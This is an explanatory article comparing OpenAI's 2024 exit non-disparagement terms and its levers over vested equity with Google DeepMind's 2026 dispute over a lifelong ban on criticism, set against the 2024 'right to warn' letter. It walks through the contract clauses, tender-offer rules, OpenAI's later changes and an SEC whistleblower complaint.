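# Google DeepMind's 2026 non-disparagement dispute compared with OpenAI's 2024 exit terms and the "right to warn" letter

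## What is a non-disparagement clause, and why does it matter at an AI lab?

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids someone from criticising a company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secrets. Employers often include one in the papers people sign when they leave a job. These clauses often have no end date, according to the *nondisparagement clause* entry in IRMI's glossary of insurance and risk terms, so on paper they last for life.

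These clauses caused public disputes in 2024 and 2026 at two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, had required departing staff to promise never to criticize it or risk losing equity they had already earned. In June 2024, after the OpenAI dispute began, current and former AI lab employees published an open letter asking for a "right to warn", meaning the freedom to tell the public about risks without losing money or being punished. In autumn 2026, staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, objected to a lifelong ban on criticism in their employment contracts.

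### What each kind of term forbids

Suppose a researcher leaves an AI lab and tells an interviewer, "My former employer released this model too early." Whether that breaks the researcher's contract depends on its terms.

A non-disparagement clause forbids a person from making critical remarks about another party. Many American courts have held that a statement can be disparaging even if it is true, according to National Law Review's *Negotiating and Enforcing Anti-Disparagement Clauses*, a guide for employers. Part of the reasoning is that when a contract bans remarks that are "disparaging or defamatory", courts tend to assume that the parties meant the two words to have different meanings. Defamation already covers damaging falsehoods, so disparagement must cover more than that. The Court of Appeals of Georgia applied this principle when it upheld a judgment against former employees who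 had broken a settlement by passing on accurate information about their old employer.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that "criticism is not disparagement." That distinction makes sense in everyday English, where "disparage" suggests contempt and "released too early" is a professional judgement. But American courts have also read the word to mean anything that detracts or discredits, which mostly erases the distinction. A British court might read it more narrowly, and much depends on the exact wording of the clause.

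A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, forbids disclosing non-public information. It does not by itself forbid criticism, so the researcher may tell the interviewer that the model came out too early. But if the interviewer asks how the researcher knows, the NDA rules out an answer like "The safety team had asked for six more weeks", because that is inside information. Someone who has also signed a non-disparagement clause can't make the criticism either.

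People often use "NDA" for both non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation on terms that restrict what people can say in harassment and discrimination cases, uses "NDAs" to cover non-disclosure, non-derogatory and non-disparagement clauses. The shorthand is convenient there because the law it discusses treats them all alike, but it causes confusion at the AI labs, where a company can drop its ban on criticism and keep all of its confidentiality terms.

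A non-compete clause restricts where a researcher works next, usually by barring them from joining or founding a rival for some period. It does not cover criticism of the former employer. California, OpenAI's home state, bans such clauses for employees almost entirely.

### When the employee signs

The same non-disparagement clause can be fair or harsh depending on when the employer presents it, because the timing determines what the signer gets in return and what they lose by refusing.

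Many Google DeepMind employees in London accepted their clause as a condition of getting the job, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which relays Washington Post reporting. Refusing could mean losing the job offer, which may be tolerable for a sought-after researcher who has other offers. But recruits sign before they have seen anything they might want to criticise, so they cannot know what they are giving up. The promise may only begin to matter years later, over a product or a contract that did not exist when they joined.

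People who sign when they leave have seen the company from the inside, so they can better judge what their silence is worth. In an ordinary severance deal, the employer pays extra money to those who sign, and those who refuse keep everything they have already earned. OpenAI's 2024 terms were different. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, reported that departing employees who declined to sign could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. By her account, those who signed got nothing extra and only kept what they already had.

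The third occasion is a settlement, where employer and employee are already in dispute and the employee gives up a legal claim, usually for money. Legal Choices' *What is a confidentiality clause or agreement?*, a British consumer guide, explains that the departing employee usually may not tell anyone the details. An employee who refuses to sign can still take the claim to a tribunal or court. Under British law, employees must have independent legal advice before they sign away statutory employment claims in such an agreement. This is probably the most balanced of the three situations, but the UK government consultation describes employers who exploited the imbalance of power at work to get silence terms signed.

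### Vesting, profit participation units and tender offers

Losing vested equity is a more serious threat than it may sound to someone who has never held shares in a private company.

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company's value. Equity vests, which means that employees earn it in stages by staying. If a company grants 400 units that vest in equal yearly parts over four years, someone who leaves after two years keeps 200 units and forfeits the rest. Employees ordinarily think of vested equity as theirs for good, like salary they have already received.

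The form of the equity also matters. Most start-ups give staff either options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, or restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises to hand over shares once certain conditions are met. In 2024 OpenAI's staff instead held profit participation units (PPUs), which Victor and Woo describe in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* as essentially rights to future profits. Sherwood News connects these units to the company's unusual structure, in which outside investors had a similar arrangement: they put money into a for-profit subsidiary and received a claim on its profits without owning part of OpenAI itself. *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a brochure from the wealth manager Aspiriant, says that PPUs, unlike options, don't have to be exercised (the step of paying the fixed price to obtain the share), and that newer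 grants come as RSUs. A PPU holder therefore has a contractual claim whose security depends heavily on the terms the company wrote.

OpenAI was not listed in 2024, so its staff could not sell their units on an open market, as owners of listed shares can on any trading day. To turn the units into money, they depended on tender offers, which are sales that the company arranges at a set price and under its own rules about who may take part.

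Fortune (2024) reported that in a December 2024 sale, roughly 400 current and former OpenAI employees could sell shares to SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, at $210 each. SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion worth, an average of $4 million per person if the sellers used the full amount. Only people who had received their units more than two years earlier could take part. The following year's sale, at a valuation of $500 billion, was instead open to current and former staff with at least two years' service, according to Fortune (2025).

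The sums have grown since. In August 2026 the Chinese finance site 金融界 reported in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) that OpenAI had bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, at a valuation of $852 billion. The article describes company-run tenders as the main way for employees to sell shares before a stock market listing, although some also sell privately. Two months earlier, Wilson (2026) wrote in *AI liquidity* that staff at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion.

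A company that runs the tender offers for its equity can put pressure on people who left years ago without cancelling anything they own. If it excludes a former employee from a sale, that person keeps their vested units but may have nobody to sell them to, possibly for years. For someone with most of their savings in those units, the prospect of exclusion could be nearly as frightening as losing them outright.

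### The arguments over silence

The employees' case starts from their access to information that the public lacks. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter published in June 2024, said that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The signatories believed the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They argued that until governments oversee the labs effectively, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. DeepMind employees made much the same point in 2026. One told the Washington Post that "often this is the only way that people find out" about harms (quoted in Wilkins).

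This argument doesn't explain why removing a non-disparagement clause would help. If the public lacks inside information, the obstacle is the "broad confidentiality agreements" that the letter also complains about, so lifting a ban on criticism would not release any test results.

A non-disparagement clause matters partly because a former employee's judgment can be useful even when the evidence for it is confidential. If several people who worked on a model's safety say that it was released too early, a regulator or legislator learns where to look and whom to question. Much useful criticism also relies only on public information. Labs publish safety reports and policies, and a former employee may be the best person to explain why a published test is weak. A non-disparagement clause blocks that explanation even though every fact in it is public. Still, outsiders cannot easily check a judgment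 given without evidence, and the company can reply that the critic bears a grudge or knew only some of the facts.

The clause's lifelong duration adds to the employees' case. While they are employed, most critics face dismissal at worst, and that threat ends when they leave. Under a lifelong clause, they could still be sued. Liguori had always been prepared to be fired for activism, but told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

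Employers usually defend silence terms by citing trade secrets, reputation and the orderly settlement of disputes. The need to protect trade secrets is real, and the UK government accepts that employers often use NDAs legitimately to guard sensitive business information. But that need justifies confidentiality agreements, not a ban on criticism that reveals no secrets. Saying that a model was "released too early", for example, gives a competitor nothing to copy. Employers and their critics are close on this point, since *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepts that public warnings should leave trade secrets and other intellectual property appropriately protected.

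The reason that fits a ban on criticism is protecting the company's reputation. Former researchers speak with an insider's authority, so an unfair accusation from one can drive away customers and recruits. Defamation law offers little protection against harsh but honest opinions, so companies use contracts to prevent them. But a non-disparagement clause also blocks accurate warnings, which are likely to be more damaging than unfair accusations at a company whose products may endanger the public.

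The argument for using non-disparagement clauses in settlements is stronger. *Two Can Keep a Secret… If the Contract Holds Up*, an article from the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes how both sides benefit, since the employer can end a meritless claim without publicity and the employee knows that the complaint will not follow them to later jobs. IRMI notes that some clauses are mutual, so the employer also agrees not to disparage the employee. But this argument depends on there being a dispute to settle and two parties with something to trade. It does little to justify a clause that new recruits sign before any dispute exists, or one that departing employees sign to keep what they have already earned.

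### The three episodes

- May 2024: Piper reports that OpenAI's exit papers forbid former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and that those who refuse to sign can lose their vested equity.
- June 2024: On 4 June thirteen current and former AI lab employees publish the "right to warn" letter. Time counts eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, six of the thirteen anonymous.
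- October to December 2026: Liguori resigns from Google DeepMind on 20 October in protest at its military contracts, as Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports, and speaks publicly despite the clause. In early November colleagues press for its removal from existing contracts. Google replies that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed its terms for new hires, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post. On 1 December Steinhorn reports that the company is looking to amend existing contracts as well.

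## How did OpenAI's exit papers tie silence to vested equity?

In mid-May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its superalignment team, which worked on managing the risks of powerful AI models. Ilya Sutskever, also the company's chief scientist, left with a polite farewell. Jan Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." Former colleagues stayed quiet too, and outsiders speculated about forced exits or a dangerous secret project. On 17 May Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, attributed the silence instead to the paperwork that people signed when they left.

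Five days later she published a second report in Vox, this time with leaked documents. The power to cancel vested units was in one contract, the promise of silence was in another, and a short letter sent when an employee resigned connected the two.

### The power to cancel vested units

OpenAI's staff held their units through a holding company, Aestas Management Company, LLC, which was a member of a second company, Aestas, LLC. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), dated 10 April 2023, sets the rules on leaving, and its terms extend to the individual employees behind the holding company.

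Under the standard schedule, a quarter of an employee's units vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Employees who left forfeited their unvested units, as is usual, but section 7.5(c) of the agreement also put their vested units at risk. A former employee had to give the company a signed general release within 60 days of leaving. If they didn't, their units were reduced to zero, effective from the day they left, and they had to return any payouts on those units since then.

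A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events. Section 7.5(c) describes roughly that, mentioning claims about the company up to the date of departure but not criticism. An employee who read the clause on joining could reasonably have expected to give up only some possible lawsuits.

However, the same clause required each release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI decided what the release would contain, within some limits. The release could not take away a former employee's right to indemnification (the company's promise to cover certain legal costs and losses), some overdue payouts, or rights relating to events after the departure. None of these limits mentions speech. A departing employee's lawyer might still have argued that a lifelong promise about future statements does not belong in a release of past claims, but that would have been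 risky for someone with most of their savings in the units.

### What the employee signed

OpenAI (2024) prepared an exit letter and a General Release for an employee who had resigned. Most of the letter covers routine matters such as final pay, health insurance, expense reports and the return of laptops, but it also requires the employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain" any vested units. The letter declares them a "Withdrawn Member" from their last day, and becoming one starts the 60-day period in the equity agreement.

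Under paragraph 1 of OpenAI's release, the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date" in return for signing. Paragraph 2 provides for no other payment. The equity agreement had always made the units conditional on a release, so OpenAI could say that it was giving employees something by letting them keep the units. But for employees who regarded the units as already theirs, signing meant giving up their freedom to criticise in return for nothing.

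In paragraph 6, the employee waives nearly every legal claim against OpenAI, including claims for discrimination, retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allows. In paragraph 14, the non-disparagement clause, the employee agrees not to make "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause also covers statements about the company's officers, directors, employees and investors. It has no end date, which is why Piper described it as lasting for the rest of a person's life.

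In paragraph 10 the employee promises to keep the terms of the release confidential "now and forever". They may tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but are liable if any of those people passes the information on. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would break it. That goes slightly beyond the wording, which protects the "terms" and doesn't separately mention the agreement's existence. In practice the difference was small, because former employees could not explain their silence without revealing a term.

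Under paragraph 11, anyone who signs and later speaks becomes liable for all the damages OpenAI might suffer, with no upper limit. If OpenAI proves a breach, it can also recover the equity and its legal fees, so people who sign must still stay quiet to keep their units. Disputes go to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, not to a judge or jury.

The release still let former employees complain to federal and state agencies and take part in their investigations, although they gave up any money that might come from doing so. They also kept any rights that cannot be waived under the National Labor Relations Act, the American law that protects workers who act together over pay and conditions. Someone worried about a dangerous model could report it to a government agency with power over the matter, if there was one, but the release made it risky to tell a newspaper.

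### How far the promise reached

Former employees disagreed about what paragraph 14 covered. Besides the ban on disparagement, the paragraph contains a promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relations with staff, suppliers and investors. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from the weeks after Piper's reports, treated this promise as a ban on almost anything that might damage the company's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, objected that the promise only stopped people from taking OpenAI's business relationships for themselves. The post's writers added his objection and said they were not confident he was wrong.

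Hilton's reading seems more natural for the part about interference. The ban on disparaging statements is harder to read narrowly. A former employee could argue that a sober safety warning is meant to inform the public, so it isn't "calculated to harm" anyone's reputation. But a company could reply that the harm was foreseeable, and former employees would be risking their equity on an arbitrator's view of their motives.

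Not everyone who signed felt this pressure. One former employee, who later worked at the AI evaluation group METR, commented under the *Canaries* post that they had signed and assumed the clause did not cover factual or reasonable criticism. It had almost certainly never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back the equity. They felt more constrained by confidentiality agreements and by the informal ways labs can make life difficult for critics and their colleagues. This is one person's account, and they had sold all their equity the year before. But it suggests that other pressures would have kept some people silent even without paragraph 14.

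Because of the secrecy clause, the public had no way of knowing whether a former employee was free to criticise OpenAI. If someone leaves a company and never criticises it, people may conclude that they have no serious complaints. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated from an incomplete list of former staff that more than 500 people might have signed, and noted that several people on the list now worked on AI policy or safety testing. A commenter replied that people in those jobs usually avoid attacking individual companies to avoid seeming partisan. That is probably true, but a regulator who chooses to be discreet is in a different position from one who would lose money by speaking.

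The exit terms were also secret, so former employees could not warn current colleagues about what they would have to sign. Many staff learned of the terms only when they resigned, by which point their equity had vested and they had little bargaining power.

### Seven days to decide

The equity agreement gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but OpenAI's release became void if they did not sign it within seven days. Employees who missed that deadline did not immediately lose their units, but they then depended on OpenAI to provide another release before the 60 days ran out.

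Vox reviewed two cases in which the papers gave employees seven days to sign. In spring 2024, one employee asked for another week to review the documents, and a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When a second employee asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that "we're just doing things by the book".

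The equity agreement does not support that last remark. It set a 60-day deadline, which OpenAI had repeated in its exit letter. The seven-day limit came from the release, which OpenAI had drafted. A week is very little time to find an employment lawyer and have them review a release, an equity agreement and the grant papers, especially for someone also looking for a job. Yet paragraph 9 of the release required employees to state that they were signing without duress and had either used a lawyer or chosen not to.

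Piper asked four experts in employment and labour law whether any of this was standard. One of them, the California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". According to Vox, most former employees gave in and signed.

### The second lever: who may sell

One former employee refused to sign the first version and went to a lawyer. The company then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units. In new papers, which Vox also reviewed, OpenAI warned that people who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in other sales that the company arranged.

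Section 7.9 of the equity agreement gave OpenAI this power. It let the manager of Aestas, an OpenAI company, decide when each tender offer took place, at what price, how many units people could sell and who could take part. Under section 7.2, holders also could not transfer their units to anyone else without the company's consent. The former employee who commented under the *Canaries* post ran into this restriction when OpenAI did not let them donate their equity or give it to a colleague.

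Excluding someone from tender offers had advantages for OpenAI over cancelling their units. The company could truthfully say that it had taken nothing, and there was no 60-day limit. If a former employee signed, kept their units and criticised the company three years later, OpenAI could exclude them from the next sale, and section 7.9 did not require it to give a reason.

When Vox asked whether OpenAI had used this tactic or planned to, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell their equity at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. The reply covered people who had joined a competitor but not people who had refused to sign. Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat and reported no case in which OpenAI carried it out.

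Including these two levers, the documents gave OpenAI five ways to reduce, freeze or buy out equity that a former employee had already earned.

| Source of the power | When OpenAI could use it | Effect on vested units |
|---|---|---|
| Equity agreement, section 7.5(c) | The former employee had not signed a release within 60 days | Units fall to zero |
| Equity agreement, section 7.5(d) | OpenAI had removed the holder for cause, for harm to the company's interests, or for certain breaches of the ownership rules | OpenAI may reduce units to zero |
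| Equity agreement, section 7.8(g) | At any time after departure | OpenAI may buy the units at "Fair Market Value" |
| Equity agreement, section 7.9 | At each tender offer | Holder keeps the units but cannot sell them |
| General Release, paragraph 11 | OpenAI had proved that a signatory broke the agreement | OpenAI may recover the units |

Vox summarised section 7.5(d) of the OpenAI agreement as a power to wipe out the equity of anyone the company dismissed. The wording is narrower in one respect, since dismissal alone was not enough. The company had to find cause, decide in good faith that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, or rely on one of the ownership rules. A damaging public critic might meet the second condition. It is less clear that OpenAI could have used the clause against someone who had already resigned in the ordinary way.

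If OpenAI used its power to buy people out, they would receive cash but lose their share in any later growth. The company was worth about $80 billion when Piper's reports appeared and $852 billion in August 2026. The value of each unit will have grown proportionally less, because OpenAI issued new equity in between, but someone it had bought out in 2024 would still have missed a very large gain.

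### What Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose work included forecasting AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He then refused to sign the exit papers and was ready to lose all his vested equity, which made up most of his wealth. In June, when he helped organise the "right to warn" letter, he valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished.

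His choice looked like this under the documents:

- If he signed, he kept units worth about $1.7 million on paper. He could not criticise OpenAI or reveal the terms, and he risked the units and further damages if he did.
- If he refused and OpenAI applied section 7.5(c), the $1.7 million became zero after 60 days.
- If he refused and OpenAI only shut him out of tender offers, he still owned $1.7 million of units but could not turn any of it into cash until the company relented or its equity became tradable in some other way.

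The figure was an estimate. The units were claims on future profits, and OpenAI warns on the first page of the equity agreement that it may never make a profit. But some staff had already sold their units for cash in tender offers, so he had good reason to treat the money as real.

By refusing to sign, Kokotajlo kept the freedom to give his opinion of the company, to tell people what the exit papers contained and to sue over past events. He was still bound by a separate confidentiality agreement, which OpenAI's employees signed when they started work and which stayed in force whether or not they signed anything on leaving. Everyone who signed the exit papers had promised to keep the terms secret, so someone who hadn't was especially useful to a journalist. In her first report, Piper cited his public statement that he had given up a large sum to leave without signing.

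Kokotajlo probably had not lost the units by then. If his employment ended in April, the 60 days ran out between 31 May and 29 June, after OpenAI's mid-May promise not to cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it had never cancelled any, even if Kokotajlo sincerely believed he had surrendered his.

### What Altman said, and what he had signed

OpenAI did not comment in time for Piper's first report. Afterwards, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

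On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on social media, repeating that the company had never taken back vested equity and writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity and apologised for it. He wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

The leaked documents show what OpenAI could do and what it threatened to do, but they contain no example of a cancellation, so they don't contradict his claim that the company never took anyone's equity. That claim is less reassuring than it sounds, because if nearly everyone signs under threat, the company rarely has to decide whether to carry the threat out.

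The statement "Vested equity is vested equity" was wrong as a description of the contracts, though it may have been a sincere promise about the future. Section 7.5(c) made keeping vested units depend on a signature, and OpenAI had told departing staff so in writing.

The argument over what executives knew rests mainly on signatures. According to Vox, Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice-president in charge of personnel, signed the exit letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. The copy of the letter lists Kwon as general counsel, although he was chief strategy officer by the time of the reports. Altman signed the equity agreement three times, once for the OpenAI company that managed Aestas and twice for Aestas's members, under a power of attorney held by that company. The people whose units were at stake therefore did not sign this version of the agreement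 themselves.

Gizmodo concluded that the documents "suggest Altman did know". They make his apology harder to accept, since he had approved the cancellation power 13 months earlier. But his signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, which is on page 51 of a dense legal agreement, and chief executives sign many papers that their lawyers have prepared. His apology was also for a provision in the exit papers, and none of the published signatures on those papers is his.

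The documents also don't establish whether Altman knew of the lifelong ban on criticism. The agreement he signed required a release of claims, but the non-disparagement clause was in a separate document with Lightcap's name on it. Altman might have known that departing employees had to sign something to keep their units without knowing that it would bar them from criticizing OpenAI.

Kwon's position was more awkward. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, he wrote that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and he took responsibility for the delay. Yet the exit letter is short, and the sentence that makes vested units depend on a release is in plain English. It is hard to see how the company's top lawyer could sign such a letter and miss it. Perhaps he knew of the requirement and only later recognised how it looked to the people leaving,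 but that would be a failure of judgement, and his message made it sound like an oversight.

Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have entered the equity agreement without Altman's knowledge, but the company did not answer directly. Kwon apologised in a statement for the distress to former staff and said the company was working on a fix. By the evening of 22 May, OpenAI had also announced that it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Neither that announcement nor Altman's apology included a promise to let people who had refused to sign take part in tender offers.

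## What did OpenAI change, and what did it leave in place?

OpenAI changed its terms in stages between May and August 2024. It announced some changes publicly, wrote to former employees about others, and later said it had amended the underlying documents. A former employee in a dispute with OpenAI could rely more safely on an amended contract than on a post by its chief executive.

### The notices of May 2024

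In a public post on 18 May, Altman promised not to take back vested equity. He also said that the company was already fixing its standard exit papers and that worried former employees could contact him. Those who had signed still had to ask individually to be released from their agreements.

Four days later, OpenAI went further by dropping the non-disparagement clause for people who left from then on. It also told Vox that it was releasing former employees from their existing non-disparagement promises, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", and would contact them to say so.

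OpenAI sent the individual messages on 23 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It told each recipient that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". The assurance therefore also covered people like Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) that OpenAI would also not enforce the non-solicitation terms, which restrict former employees from recruiting their old colleagues.

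Outsiders could not easily tell whether everyone had received the message. Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Some readers of Mowshowitz's essay suspected that the company had skipped prominent safety researchers, since anyone still bound could not safely complain. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* recorded a few answers. Beth Barnes, the head of research at METR, reported that OpenAI had recently released her, and three others who had seemed likely to be bound said they had never signed.

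Piper thought the release was genuine. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the change later told her that OpenAI had released them, and she had heard from nobody who had been left out. She said people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get the email but could get a release by writing to the personnel department. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI kept its word to ordinary former staff, although it depends on people coming forward.

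### The exception for mutual agreements

OpenAI kept mutual non-disparagement agreements in force, meaning those in which it had also promised not to criticise the employee. It did not publish a list of the people bound by them. Mowshowitz guessed that these people included senior figures with the bargaining power to negotiate their own exit terms, such as Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic.

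The exception for mutual agreements is defensible, because someone who negotiated one got something in return, unlike the employees who signed the standard release. If OpenAI canceled the whole agreement, that person would lose the company's promise not to disparage them. But OpenAI could have released the employee and kept its own promise, or offered each person the choice.

The exception probably covers few people, but they may be unusually well informed. A former executive who took part in decisions about safety and fundraising knows things an ordinary engineer doesn't. If such a person stays silent, the public can't tell whether a contract is the reason.

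### Why a promise not to cancel is weaker than giving up the power

In the May messages, OpenAI promised how it would act, but the messages did not themselves change the equity agreement. Section 7.5(c) of that agreement still made vested units depend on a signed release.

Suppose a former employee who refused to sign criticises OpenAI three years later, under new managers. If OpenAI has amended the agreement, the managers have no power to use. If it has only promised not to use the power, they could argue that the promise was never binding, and the former employee might have to fight that claim with most of their savings at stake.

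Mowshowitz thought the May promise was not legally binding. Contracts normally require each side to give something, and the former employees had given nothing in return. He also pointed out that OpenAI had written that it did not "intend" to enforce the terms, and intentions can change.

He may have understated the strength of the employees' legal position. American courts sometimes hold a company to a promise that someone has reasonably relied on, even without a new contract. A former employee who kept the email and then criticised OpenAI would have a strong argument, and punishing them would badly embarrass the company. Even so, a contract that settled the question would protect employees better than an argument that would probably win in a dispute.

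Under section 7.5(c), the units of anyone who did not sign within 60 days fell to zero, apparently without any decision by OpenAI. A promise not to cancel units does not quite cover an automatic reduction, so people who had refused to sign needed OpenAI to waive or remove the rule.

On 1 August 2024, Altman wrote that in May OpenAI had "voided" its non-disparagement terms and the provisions that gave it the right to cancel vested equity, according to The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, added that OpenAI had since updated its documents. If those documents included the equity agreement, former employees no longer had to trust OpenAI not to cancel their equity. But OpenAI did not publish the new wording with the announcement, so outsiders could not check which clauses it had removed.

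### Who may sell

The May promises left out tender offers, and Mowshowitz called OpenAI's control over them its "ace in the hole".

The old rules divided sellers into three groups, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024), which drew on internal documents. Current employees sold first. Former employees typically sold months later, and in at least two tender offers they could sell only $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current employees. Former employees who had joined competitors could not take part in the official offer and had to arrange direct sales to OpenAI or to investors it had approved.

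OpenAI said it dealt with former staff separately to avoid delays for current employees. It said it excluded competitors' employees because the law required it to give all participants in a tender offer the same information, which had included detailed financial data and unannounced terms of its deals with Microsoft. The second reason is legitimate, but it does not explain why former employees who had not joined a competitor had a lower limit.

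In late May a former employee asked OpenAI whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell their units back. He had received no answer when CNBC published its report on 11 June. Exit papers still required anyone taking part in a sale to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". A spokesperson told CNBC that eligible former staff had been able to sell at the same price whatever they "signed at departure". This improved on OpenAI's earlier reply to Vox, which had not covered people who refused to sign, but the word "eligible" left the company room to decide who qualified.

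OpenAI's power to buy units back at "Fair Market Value" worried former staff because, whenever they received units, they had to file a form with the IRS stating that the grant's fair market value was $0. Some asked whether OpenAI could take the units for nothing. The form is weak evidence that it could, since a claim on future profits can be worth nothing when granted but become very valuable later. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell at $0.

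About a week later, OpenAI changed the rules in a document distributed through its equity management software. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and that people who had joined competitors would no longer be excluded. OpenAI also promised not to enforce any provision that forced holders to sell at fair market value, and to revise its documents accordingly. If holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy, however, OpenAI would still cut back former employees' sales first.

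In the December 2024 sale to SoftBank, current employees could each sell up to $10 million, as Goldman reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (2024), but former employees were guaranteed only $2 million in sales, which had previously been their maximum. SoftBank would buy at most $1.6 billion of the $2 billion in eligible units, so former employees' sales would be cut back only if nearly everyone sold as much as they could.

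OpenAI took longer to address equity donations. It had let current staff donate some of their equity to charity in 2021 and 2022, with tax benefits, but the June 2024 document did not mention this. In November 2025 the company opened a new donation round that included former employees, according to *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (Field, 2025). A source told Field that the round was about 18 months late, and the short deadline made it hard for some people to take part.

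By August 2024, OpenAI had responded in some way to each of the five powers its documents had given it over former employees' units.

| Power | What OpenAI promised or changed | How it did so |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel units if the holder signed no release | Promised not to cancel them, then said it had voided the power | Individual messages, then a public statement |
| Cancel units after removing the holder for cause | Covered by the promise not to cancel "any" vested units | Individual messages |
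| Buy units at "Fair Market Value" | Promised not to force sales and to revise the documents | Notice to equity holders |
| Exclude holders from tender offers | Equalised sales limits and admitted competitors' staff, but kept priority for current employees | Notice to equity holders |
| Recover units from someone who broke the release | Promised not to cancel units, and released most signatories from the ban on criticism | Individual messages |

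OpenAI's commitments were weakest on exclusion from tender offers. Equal limits help only people OpenAI allows to take part in a sale, and in the June notice, as CNBC described it, the company did not promise never to exclude someone for criticising it.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more OpenAI whistleblowers also took the agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices how companies treat investors. Their lawyer said in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) that his firm had filed a formal complaint and then, on 1 July 2024, written to the SEC's chairman to press for an investigation. The Washington Post reported on the letter on 13 July.

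The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. The rule forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can therefore break the rule through the wording of its contracts, even if it never sues anyone.

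The whistleblowers alleged four faults in OpenAI's agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the terms were evidence of a violation.
- Employees gave up the financial rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

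The secrecy clause in the General Release that Vox published, and its waiver of any money from agency complaints, closely match the last two of these allegations. The release supports the first two less well because it let people complain to federal agencies. The complaint also covered employment and severance agreements, which OpenAI may have worded differently.

OpenAI did not publicly answer each of these points, but its spokesperson Hannah Wong said in July that the company had "made important changes to our departure process to remove nondisparagement terms". The whistleblowers had anticipated this reply in their letter, citing the SEC's first case under the rule. In that 2015 case, the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording and to contact employees who had signed the old version. Under that precedent, OpenAI's changes might reduce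 a penalty but would not rule one out.

No penalty or settlement over OpenAI's agreements is publicly known. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so this does not show that it rejected the complaint.

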